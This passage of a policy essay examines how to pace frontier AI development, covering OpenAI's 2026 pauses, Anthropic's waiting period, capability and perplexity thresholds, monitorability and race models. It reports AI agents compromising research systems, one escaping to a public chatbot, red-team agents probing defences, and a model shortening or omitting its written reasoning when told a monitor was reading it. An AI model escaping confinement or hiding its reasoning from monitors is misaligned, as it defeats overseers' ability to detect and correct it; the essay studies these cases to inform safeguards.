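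There is no published figure for how much better each new model is at AI research than the last. If the improvement is small, f is close to 1 and the wait causes almost no delay, but if the new model is far better, f is low and the wait delays progress by nearly its full length. The rule would therefore slow a sudden jump more than a routine improvement, which is arguably what a regulator would want.

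### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped work twice in 2026 because of what its agents had done, and both times it restarted once it had better protections rather than on a fixed date. On 20 July it shut down a service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with a possible route to the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to execute code, then decided case by case which work could restart.

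OpenAI also paused RL, the stage of training it considered most dangerous, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned RL run was still on hold, and its *Path to Astra* dates the restart to 28 August. Before restarting the run, the company used smaller training runs and tests to check how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products also continued.

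Research had to meet new conditions before it could restart. OpenAI required stronger sandboxes for untrusted code and began to separate its networks so that one break-in would not provide a route to the internet. It also required monitoring for all RL and tests with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a monitor finds a likely breach of a critical boundary, the company expects staff to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first, and in mid-August much of the work on Astra was still waiting.

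These safeguards continue to slow OpenAI after the pause. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks. If a developer had a fixed number of chips and monitored everything it ran on them, it would get 83% (100/120) as much work done as before. OpenAI's loss is smaller because it doesn't monitor every kind of computing, and it can buy more chips. But the comparison with the table suggests that careful monitoring could slow a developer at least as much as a 14-day wait.

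The new protections soon failed. An agent escaped to a public chatbot on 20 September, and OpenAI then stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models. It resumed both 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause covered the most capable models, so work on weaker ones could continue.

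OpenAI allowed the restart after teams of agents had attacked its defences and engineers had repaired what the agents broke. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, OpenAI says it used its strongest models for these attacks. After the Hugging Face incident, it had kept a few services connected to the internet, such as logging and password checking. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They did not find an easy way to reach the internet without the monitors noticing.

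OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access and intends to keep doing so until it considers its safeguards adequate. Outsiders have checked only part of this. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in a separate review and had not yet verified OpenAI's repairs.

The two pauses show that a company can learn a lot in a few weeks if it has agents to do the searching. Eleven days were enough to expose flaws that people had overlooked. The pauses also show that resuming work is little evidence that the repairs are sufficient, because another agent got out a few weeks after OpenAI restarted following its August repairs. Both pauses were mainly about confining models, so researchers would have learned less from them about why the models tried to get out, which was the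 more important question for the next generation.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called such changes of pace a good first step but asked for something more predictable. He told Fortune (2026) that pacing should be verifiable across the frontier and that companies should spend the extra time on serious preventive controls. OpenAI has since made part of its process routine. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers. The first review can stop a model before employees use it for practical work, which a rule about public release would not do. But it sets no minimum time, so a model can move into internal use as soon as it passes.

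### Whether 14 days is too short to matter

Häggström finds Anthropic's 14-day wait so inadequate that he can hardly describe it. He supposes that, once recursive self-improvement takes off, six more generations will produce a model that Anthropic can no longer stop. Six waits would then postpone disaster by 84 days. He considers even this estimate generous, because it assumes that nobody makes any progress during the waits and that researchers don't save up ideas to use as soon as each one ends.

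His arithmetic is right, and the formula above supports his point as long as development is slow. In a fast process, an added 84 days would be a large part of the total. If each generation took ten days, six generations would take 144 days instead of 60. This would be little comfort to someone who expects the process to end in catastrophe, because the catastrophe would still happen, only later.

The value of the extra days depends on what a company does when it finds something wrong. If the new model joins capability research on day 15 regardless of what researchers find, the rule gains only 84 days. If researchers find a fault during one of the six waits that is serious enough for Anthropic to stop, the rule may prevent the disaster Häggström fears. They have a poor chance of finding such a fault in 14 days, particularly in a model that recognises tests, but a better chance than they would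 have without the wait.

According to The Straits Times, Amodei responds to the complaint that the delay is too short by saying that even a limited delay prevents a new model from starting on its successor immediately. This is true, but it is a modest claim. A short delay establishes a habit that the company can extend, and it lets the company learn how much disruption a wait causes. Amodei's argument doesn't show that two weeks is long enough for people to understand a model.

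By Häggström's own method, the legal wait would add far more, since six waits of 60 to 90 days total 360 to 540 days. He accepts that Amodei has proposed the wait but criticises him for not adopting it before OpenAI and others are bound by it too. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. He wants Anthropic to stop and to raise awareness of the danger.

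Amodei rejects the premise. He believes that Anthropic can build AI safely and writes that the company would stop if it came to think otherwise. He also fears that authoritarian states would get ahead if others stopped. The two men therefore disagree more about how dangerous the work is than about what 14 days can achieve. Anyone who shares Häggström's estimate of the danger should find even 90 days inadequate. A reader who accepts Amodei's estimate could still reasonably ask why Anthropic doesn't try 30 days.

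### What outsiders can't see

Anthropic's critics cannot tell how much the pretraining delay changed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished pretraining some models and now be using its chips for the later stages, as it would have done anyway. A developer needs time for RL between large pretraining runs. If Anthropic had always intended to start pretraining in January, it would be presenting its normal schedule as a sacrifice.

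Other commenters thought this unlikely. One argued that using such a publicly announced delay as a cover for racing ahead would be outrageous, and expected that someone would expose it. Another argued that Anthropic would lose most of its credibility for a very small gain. These are reasonable arguments against an outright lie, but a company can mislead without lying. Internal schedules often slip, and November may have been an ambitious target that the company would have missed by three weeks anyway. Amodei would then be truthfully reporting a six-week delay, even though only half of it was due to safety.

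The staff transfers and the 18,000 repairs are some evidence that Anthropic used the time as it promised, although these figures also come from the company. A dated plan, given to an outsider before Anthropic decided on the delay, would be much better evidence. An embedded evaluator could hold such a plan if the company allowed it enough access, but thezvi doubts that evaluators are getting all the access that the companies promised.

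The 14-day wait is easier to check than the pretraining delay, because it has a definite length and an evaluator doesn't need to know what the company would otherwise have done. The evaluator would need only the date training ended and a record of who used the model for what. That record would be easy to keep, but the exemption for safety work would make it hard to interpret.

The exemption makes sense because researchers can't study a model without using it, and the rule gives safety staff a two-week head start with the best tool in the company. But much of their work is also useful for capability. Suppose a safety researcher asks the new model to speed up the software that runs RL experiments. Alignment experiments then run faster, and so do capability experiments once the improvement is in the company's shared code. Even filtering training data, one of Amodei's examples of unremarkable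 AI assistance, can serve either purpose. A filter can remove instructions for making weapons or raise the quality of the data the next model learns from.

A longer wait would make the exemption more tempting to abuse. A company that can't use its best model for capability research for 90 days has a strong reason to describe that research as safety work, and some of its staff may sincerely believe the description. A regulator would struggle to settle such cases by asking researchers about their motives.

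During the wait, a developer could keep all code and data the new model produces in a separate store that capability researchers can't use. Safety staff would lose some time moving their work back and forth, and people would still carry ideas between teams. But an evaluator could check whether a piece of code had left the store before the wait ended, which would be simpler than deciding why someone had written it.

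## Capability thresholds instead of fixed dates

Under a threshold rule, a developer may proceed freely up to a stated level of capability, but may go beyond it only after showing that stated safeguards work, which may take a week or many years. A fixed 60-day wait ends on day 60 even if researchers found a serious fault on day 59 and don't know how to correct it. It also lasts 60 days if they finished their work in 20.

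Rules based on time and rules based on capability overlap. Anthropic's 14-day wait depends on a threshold of sorts, since it applies only to models that advance the frontier. A threshold rule also needs a testing schedule, because a developer that rarely tests its models may not notice when one passes the threshold.

### How a threshold rule works

Suppose a government wants to stop AI agents from breaking into hospitals. Regulators choose a measure, such as how many of 100 simulated hospital networks a model can break into, and set the threshold at 30. They specify what a developer must show if its model exceeds that threshold, perhaps that its monitors stop 99% of attacks in a test that outsiders designed. They also set how often the developer must test its models and name the body that decides whether the evidence is good enough.

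In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe such rules as pairs of indicators. A risk indicator measures how dangerous a model might be, and a control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. They think a company should justify each pair by modelling how the harm would occur, and should commit to pausing development or deployment if it can't reach the required level of control.

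The threshold has to be below the level where danger begins, because models improve between tests and tests can understate their abilities. Suppose danger begins at 40 networks, models gain 5 networks every three months, and skilled attackers can get 5 more out of a model than testers can. A model that scores 29 in March could reach 34 by June, or 39 in the hands of attackers, just below the danger level. If the developer tests only every six months, attackers could reach 44 before the next test.

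### Company frameworks since 2023

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities during training each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. It would also test every three months, in case people had found better ways to use an existing model. If its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities, it would pause training.

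Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Reaching a threshold can still lead to more tests and reports, but the company has not promised to always stop. Anthropic did postpone a training run nine months later, so a company can slow down without such a pledge, but outsiders can't count on it doing so.

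OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical risks, hacking and AI self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra also reached it, and was the first model OpenAI released with a High rating for self-improvement, as thezvi reports from the safety documents.

The framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, but OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating only two days before the release began, when development was mostly done. A threshold can trigger safeguards during development only if the developer tests the model during training or forecasts what it will be able to do. According to The Free Press Journal, Altman said that the older frameworks were mainly about deploying finished models and that companies now need tools for safe development.

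Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on each criterion would have scored 54% overall. Its weakest area would have been risk analysis, which covers thresholds, at 39%.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most also wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and left unclear who could make or veto the decision. Several judged their risk relative to their competitors', which Stelling and colleagues warn could let the whole industry lower its standards. Anthropic's 2026 condition about its lead raises a similar concern.

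The scores measure what companies had promised in writing in 2025, and a company may do more or less than it promises. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its head of safety systems, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its actions, Mint reported. Under a 60-day wait, OpenAI could have released the same model unchanged on day 61. But OpenAI set the bar itself and judged whether the model met it. OpenAI says an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee such decisions, but it states only that the advisory group "may" review them.

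### Perplexity as a common measure

Each company's framework relies largely on its own tests, so a threshold at one company may mean little at another. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a common first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works.

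A language model gives every possible next token a probability. To calculate perplexity, researchers take a text that was not in the training data and record the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The logarithms add up to −2.92, so the log-perplexity is 2.92 divided by 4, or 0.73, and the perplexity is 2.07. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens.

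The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for the model that began to solve open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean of the probabilities the models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity between 0.70 and 0.68, where that mean is about 50%. He doesn't know what they will be, and he warns that developers may not be testing for them.

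He chose perplexity mainly because of that ignorance, since a test of hacking can't warn anyone about an ability that nobody has thought of. Ordinary benchmarks also become too easy. GPT-4 had largely outgrown the ones used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, but researchers can calculate perplexity for models of any strength. A limit on perplexity could also catch progress that a limit on computing power would miss. According to thezvi, one METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, pointed out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using the same computing power more efficiently. A perplexity limit would catch those gains if they improved pretraining.

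Microsoft has shown that companies can compare scores, at least under favourable conditions. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had let Microsoft use its test text, and both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. For other companies, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested bits per byte, which measures uncertainty per byte of stored text instead of per token. Researchers calculate it by dividing log-perplexity by ln 2 and by the average number of bytes in a token. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.8 and four-byte tokens scores 0.29 bits per byte. Another with 0.9 and five-byte tokens scores 0.26, so it predicts text better despite its higher log-perplexity.

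### What perplexity leaves out

Pachocki accepts that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, do the same. Two developers could therefore start from equally good pretrained models and end up with very different products, depending on their reinforcement learning. Thezvi thinks a measure of pretraining alone misses at least half of what matters, but he still considers it useful and wants other companies to publish their scores.

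The choice of test text also matters. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI measured its published scores on its internal code, which outsiders can't use to check them. A model trained mainly on medical records would do badly on such a test, however capable it was in medicine. The philosopher Toby Ord has also questioned whether the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of the measurement. Thezvi doubts that it is but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI admits that it used little test data.

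Google DeepMind researchers caution that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Suppose two models must each choose between two words, twice. Model A gives the correct words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, so it gets the second one wrong. Model B gives both correct words 0.55 and gets both right. Model A still has the lower log-perplexity, 0.51 against 0.60, because it gave the first correct word such a high probability.

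Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a model is good at something dangerous. OpenAI's models became much better at hacking as their perplexity fell, but nearly everything about them was improving at the time, so we can't tell from perplexity alone how much a further fall would improve their hacking. A regulator who wanted to prevent attacks on hospitals would still need to test models' ability to carry out such attacks.

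The scale may even be misleading near its lower end. Log-perplexity has an unknown minimum above zero, because no model can predict every token with certainty. If that minimum is 0.6, GPT-4's improvement of 0.08 over GPT-3.5 removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equal improvement from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of what remained. Evenly spaced limits could therefore permit larger and larger jumps in ability.

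### What OpenAI proposed on 30 November

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned Pachocki's idea into company policy eight days after his essay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far an AI system's abilities may exceed people's. The limits could change as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand it, so better alignment alone would not justify removing the limits.

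They call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and want developers to use it alongside other evaluations. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. Pachocki also did not specify what his milestone is or how anyone would measure it, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

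In 2023, OpenAI suggested that an international authority should inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The 2026 proposal gives developers a measure to discuss but assigns nobody to apply it. It can't delay any model until someone sets a numerical threshold and chooses who will decide whether a model has crossed it.

### Why monitorability comes first

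OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability because more capable models have become harder to monitor. Much of the other evidence for safety also depends on monitorability. Stelling and colleagues list three arguments that a safety case can use: the model can't do the harm, the safeguards would prevent it, or the model is unlikely to try. A developer whose model has passed a capability threshold can seldom use the first. The second usually requires noticing what the model is attempting, and the third requires knowing whether the model behaved well only because it recognised a test. Both are harder if nobody can follow the model's reasoning.

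OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra more than 13,000 tasks to test how well it could control its written reasoning. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra changed its reasoning as instructed 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. High control is undesirable because a model that can change its reasoning on request may also be able to hide a plan from a monitor.

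When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, the model sometimes wrote much less of it. In some successful simulated attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning at all and only gave commands to its tools. A monitor would have to work out the purpose of those attacks from the commands alone. Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, called monitoring a model's reasoning a core part of the company's safety strategy that "has no good substitute now", The Stack reported.

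Other results were more favourable. OpenAI notes that the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it saw no sign of Astra hiding its reasoning inside ordinary text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, if the system that raised the warnings relied partly on written reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor.

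Competition could make the problem worse. Astra uses looped Transformers, which can pass their internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly before writing the next token, so more of the work can happen without words. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were worried less about Astra itself than about rivals taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Pachocki's proposal followed less than three months later.

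A simple standard would require each model to be at least as easy to monitor as its predecessor. Astra would have failed, because OpenAI found it significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of output. GPT-6.2 Astra might have failed too, because it is better than Astra at evading monitors in some tests. OpenAI released both models, so a serious monitorability requirement would probably have changed its own plans as well as its rivals'.

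### Three hard cases

A model just below a threshold may be almost as dangerous as one just above it, and testers may be unable to tell which side it is on. Suppose regulators required stronger safeguards for models with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours, but the plausible range ran from 5 to 40. Regulators could use the top of the range, but then every developer with a poorly measured model would face the stricter requirements. That might encourage developers to pay for better tests.

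Perplexity is easier to measure precisely, but a model at 0.701 would hardly be safer than one at 0.699. A fixed wait avoids this problem only if it applies to every new model. If it applies only to models that advance the frontier, developers will argue instead about which models do. Requirements that increase in several small steps would reduce the incentive to stop just below any one threshold.

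A developer may also learn to satisfy a measure without making its models safer. Companies usually want their models to look capable, but a capability limit gives them a reason to make a model look weak. If regulators measured perplexity on code, a company near the limit could leave most code out of pretraining and teach it to the model later. Pachocki acknowledges that newer methods can blur the line between stages of training. Regulators could make this kind of evasion harder by measuring perplexity on several kinds of text at every stage and testing what the finished model can do.

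Monitorability has the opposite problem, because the company wants a high score. The company could train the model to write reasoning that monitors approve of, and the score would improve even if the model had only learned to leave out its real plans. Testers would have to give the model opportunities to misbehave and check whether the monitor notices, without letting the company train on those situations. A fixed wait has no score to manipulate, but a company can comply with it without studying the model.

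Pachocki's limit and a fixed wait differ most when a safeguard never passes. If nobody invents a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, Pachocki's limit could indefinitely stop developers from improving pretraining, although they could continue with reinforcement learning and sell existing models. A fixed wait would allow a more capable model after 60 days with the same inadequate monitor. Someone who thinks the danger is catastrophic should prefer the indefinite stop, while someone who thinks the required evidence is unattainable or unnecessary will see it as a ban without democratic approval.

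Altman and Brockman accept the stop in principle, writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. It is less certain that a company would keep to that after several years at the limit. Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted about two and a half years. OpenAI also intends its limits to evolve, so a company that can't meet the standard has a legitimate way to ask for a lower one. A rule should therefore state in advance who may change the standard and what new evidence would justify a change. It could also let a developer prove safety by other means, such as confining the model to computers with no outside connection, although such isolation would rarely be practical for a product customers use online.

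### Requiring both a wait and evidence

Under a combined rule, a developer could proceed only when a minimum wait had ended and the safeguards had passed. If the wait is w days and the safeguards pass on day s, the earliest the developer could proceed is day max(w, s). The table shows this day for a 60-day wait that covers every new generation.

| Model and safeguards | Wait only | Threshold only | Both |
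|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold, safeguards pass on day 20 | Day 60 | Day 20 | Day 60 |
| Above the threshold, safeguards pass on day 150 | Day 60 | Day 150 | Day 150 |
| Above the threshold, safeguards never pass | Day 60 | Never | Never |
| Just below the threshold | Day 60 | Immediately | Day 60 |

Under the combined rule, the threshold stops a model from going ahead with safeguards that don't work, and the wait gives researchers time to find problems that nobody wrote into the tests. They need that time because most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify unknown risks, as Stelling and colleagues found. Before July 2026, for example, a threshold for hacking skill would not have led OpenAI to look for a message board that its agents shared.

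In the first row 40 days are lost, and in the last row 60. Regulators could reduce this loss by making the wait depend on how much the model has improved, with perhaps 14 days after a small gain and 90 after a large one. They would then need a reliable measure of improvement, so some of the arguments about perplexity would apply again.

Approval should also expire. A monitor that passed in June may fail in December if users have connected the model to new tools or attackers have found a new way to evade it, even though the model hasn't changed. Anthropic's 2023 policy partly addressed this by requiring new tests every three months as well as after each fourfold increase in effective compute. A combined rule could do the same for safeguards and suspend the approval of any developer that missed a test.

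## The cost of waiting under competition

In 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. They acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If they are right, the fourth premise is false for any company acting alone, however much its researchers would learn from the delay. What a company loses by waiting also depends on whether it can catch up after falling behind.

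### A race that rewards haste

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several companies race to build the first very powerful AI. Each company has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The company with the highest score, c − s, wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

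A company values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the company doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ is how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If μ is 10, a company that drops all its precautions will seldom change who wins. If μ is 0.1, a company that does so will always beat a rival that keeps all of its own.

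Suppose two companies have e = 1 and μ = 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. Each can delay, with a safety level of 1, or hurry, with a level of 0.8. If both delay, each has an even chance of winning and the AI is certain to work, so the race is worth 0.5 to each. If only one hurries, its head start of 0.2 raises its chance of winning to 1 − 0.8²/2, or 68%. Its AI works 80% of the time, so the race is worth 0.68 × 0.8, or 0.54, to that company. The company that delayed wins only 32% of the time.

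| Value to A, value to B | B delays | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.32, 0.54 |
| A hurries | 0.54, 0.32 | 0.40, 0.40 |

A does better by hurrying whether B delays (0.54 against 0.50) or hurries (0.40 against 0.32), and the same is true for B. Both therefore hurry and accept a 20% chance of disaster. Each gets 0.40, although both would have preferred to delay together and get 0.50.

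If the companies can choose any level of safety, they will go below 0.8, because each can still gain by cutting safety a little more. With n companies that don't know anyone's capability, Armstrong and colleagues calculate that safety settles at μ/(en), or at 1 if that number is above 1. In the example it settles at 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster and the race is worth 0.25 to each company.

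A third company would raise the risk from 50% to 67%, and five companies would raise it to 80%. Less enmity between companies would lower the risk greatly. If each of the two companies valued the other's success half as much as its own, both would choose complete safety. The risk also falls when skill matters more.

Surprisingly, the risk in the two-company example rises from 50% to 67% if each company learns its own capability, and it is also 67% if both learn each other's. A company that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead.

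### Where the industry differs from the race model

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that the race between AI companies may have no finishing line, because companies may compete to stay ahead for as long as the technology keeps improving. They also doubt that coming first is always worth much, since later companies can learn from the leader's research and know more about what customers want. If coming first is worth little, a company loses little by releasing later. But someone who expects recursive self-improvement to give one company a permanent advantage will think the race does have a finishing line.

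Companies also compete repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a single race. A company that breaks an understanding this year can expect its rivals to retaliate next year. Askell and colleagues add that very fast progress would weaken this effect, since a company might gain so much from breaking an understanding once that retaliation no longer mattered.

In the race model, a company's only reward for safety is a smaller chance of disaster if it wins. Real companies that neglect safety can also lose customers, face lawsuits or provoke regulation, which is roughly why drug makers don't race to sell untested medicines. The losers' precautions matter too, since an AI model that its developer never planned to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Anthropic has told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could lead to a public backlash and regulation that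 would harm its own business, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported.

Askell and colleagues list five things that make a company more likely to cooperate. It trusts its rivals to do the same, gains a lot if everyone cooperates, loses little if it cooperates alone, gains little by cheating, and suffers if everyone cheats. They combine these in one condition. If p is the probability that the rival delays, a company should delay when:

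p × (value if both delay) + (1 − p) × (value of delaying alone) > p × (value of hurrying alone) + (1 − p) × (value if both hurry)

In the table above, hurrying is the better choice whatever the rival does, so no value of p satisfies this condition and trust alone would not help the two companies. Now suppose that each values the other's success at half its own. Mutual delay is then worth 0.750, hurrying alone 0.704, mutual hurry 0.600 and delaying alone 0.592. A company should now delay if it thinks there is more than about a 15% chance that its rival will too. In the original example, a fine worth 0.1 for hurrying would also make delay the better choice, whatever the rival did.

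Askell and colleagues want companies to be open about their intentions and conduct because openness builds trust. In the race model, however, knowledge of capabilities adds to the danger. The two ideas are compatible if an outsider can confirm that a company keeps its promises without revealing to rivals how strong its models are. OpenAI's plan for a common perplexity measure would reveal this, and a leading company that saw a rival close behind might cut its safety work. But companies already learn much of this from public benchmarks, so secrecy may no longer be possible.

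### What a delay costs a developer

The lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. A company that releases its best model six weeks late could therefore lose most of its time in first place. However, only a handful of companies compete for the lead, so some must have lost it and regained it. The index is therefore no evidence that a company that falls behind stays behind.

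A company can also lead an index without leading the market, because customers care about price. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, after OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July.

Freedom Bunker reported that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October, replying to criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, Amodei listed nine decisions that had hurt Anthropic commercially but, in his view, made AI safer. The best known was to hold Mythos back from February until June. He also said that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons were so strict that biologists joked about them and rivals used them as a selling point.

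Amodei gave no figure for the loss from restricting Mythos, and he was defending his record. Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026, when Mythos was restricted most of the time, and by 45% in the third, after general release. The company grew fast despite the delay, though it might have grown faster without it. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* attributes the slower growth in the third quarter partly to customers' dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. If that is right, releasing a model that customers dislike can cost a company more than releasing one late.

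In its S-1, the prospectus a company must publish before selling shares to the American public, Anthropic warned that its models might improve more slowly than those of rivals with looser safety rules, according to Yeni Şafak. It also disclosed that more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. An expert on share offerings told CBS News that companies commonly list every risk they can think of (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*), so a prospectus is weak evidence of how large a risk is.

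Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise sales by 10%, releasing it six weeks late would cost the company nearly $800 million, or less than 5% of a quarter's revenue. The loss would be larger if customers signed long contracts with a rival in the meantime.

Anthropic's fixed costs limit how long it can delay a release. Since late 2025 it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers. It expects to pay SpaceXAI alone about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that Anthropic must pay even if customers use its models less, and that slow growth could put it at risk of default. A six-week delay doesn't waste this money, because the chips can run existing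 models, but falling behind for a year might ruin the company.

thezvi concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic won't pace the frontier on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't automate its research. A mandatory waiting period would slow that very plan. Yet Anthropic disclosed in the same document that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month, Tech Trenches reports. It had evidently decided that it could afford some delay without an agreement. The disclosure also makes it less likely that Amodei invented the delay for his November essay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

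Google did not wait for Anthropic and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It claims that the most recent ranks first on an index of programming agents. Google can't have trained these models in response to Anthropic's delay. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Pro疑似泄露，“AI减速”又成空话* (2026) cites a Reuters report from August that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was already pushing the Gemini teams to move faster. Anthropic also had new products to sell, because it had released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. The delay will probably hurt Anthropic in 2027, when it would otherwise have had its next generation.

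Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on 30 November, the day Amodei published his essay. They had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Tech Trenches takes the rise as a sign that investors did not see a six-week wait as a cost.

The share price on one morning can't establish that. Investors could read about the delay from 26 October, so they had probably already allowed for it. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of that day, so funds that follow those indexes had to buy the shares. A rise of 8% to $98.85 implies a previous price of about $91.50, so the shares had started to recover before the essay appeared. On the same day, OpenAI called for limits on every developer, which may have reduced the expected cost of slowing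 down.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry doesn't need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay is evidence that a company can wait without an agreement. But Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it can afford to sell a model late. Anthropic gets nearly all of its revenue from AI tools, and a company that depends on its latest model may not be able to delay releases for long.

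### How far behind the followers are

Estimates of how far Chinese and open-weight models trail the leading models range from about four months to a year. Epoch AI puts the gap between open and closed models at about four months, according to Yeni Şafak. Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. In early October, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, about eight months after Anthropic first had a model of that class.

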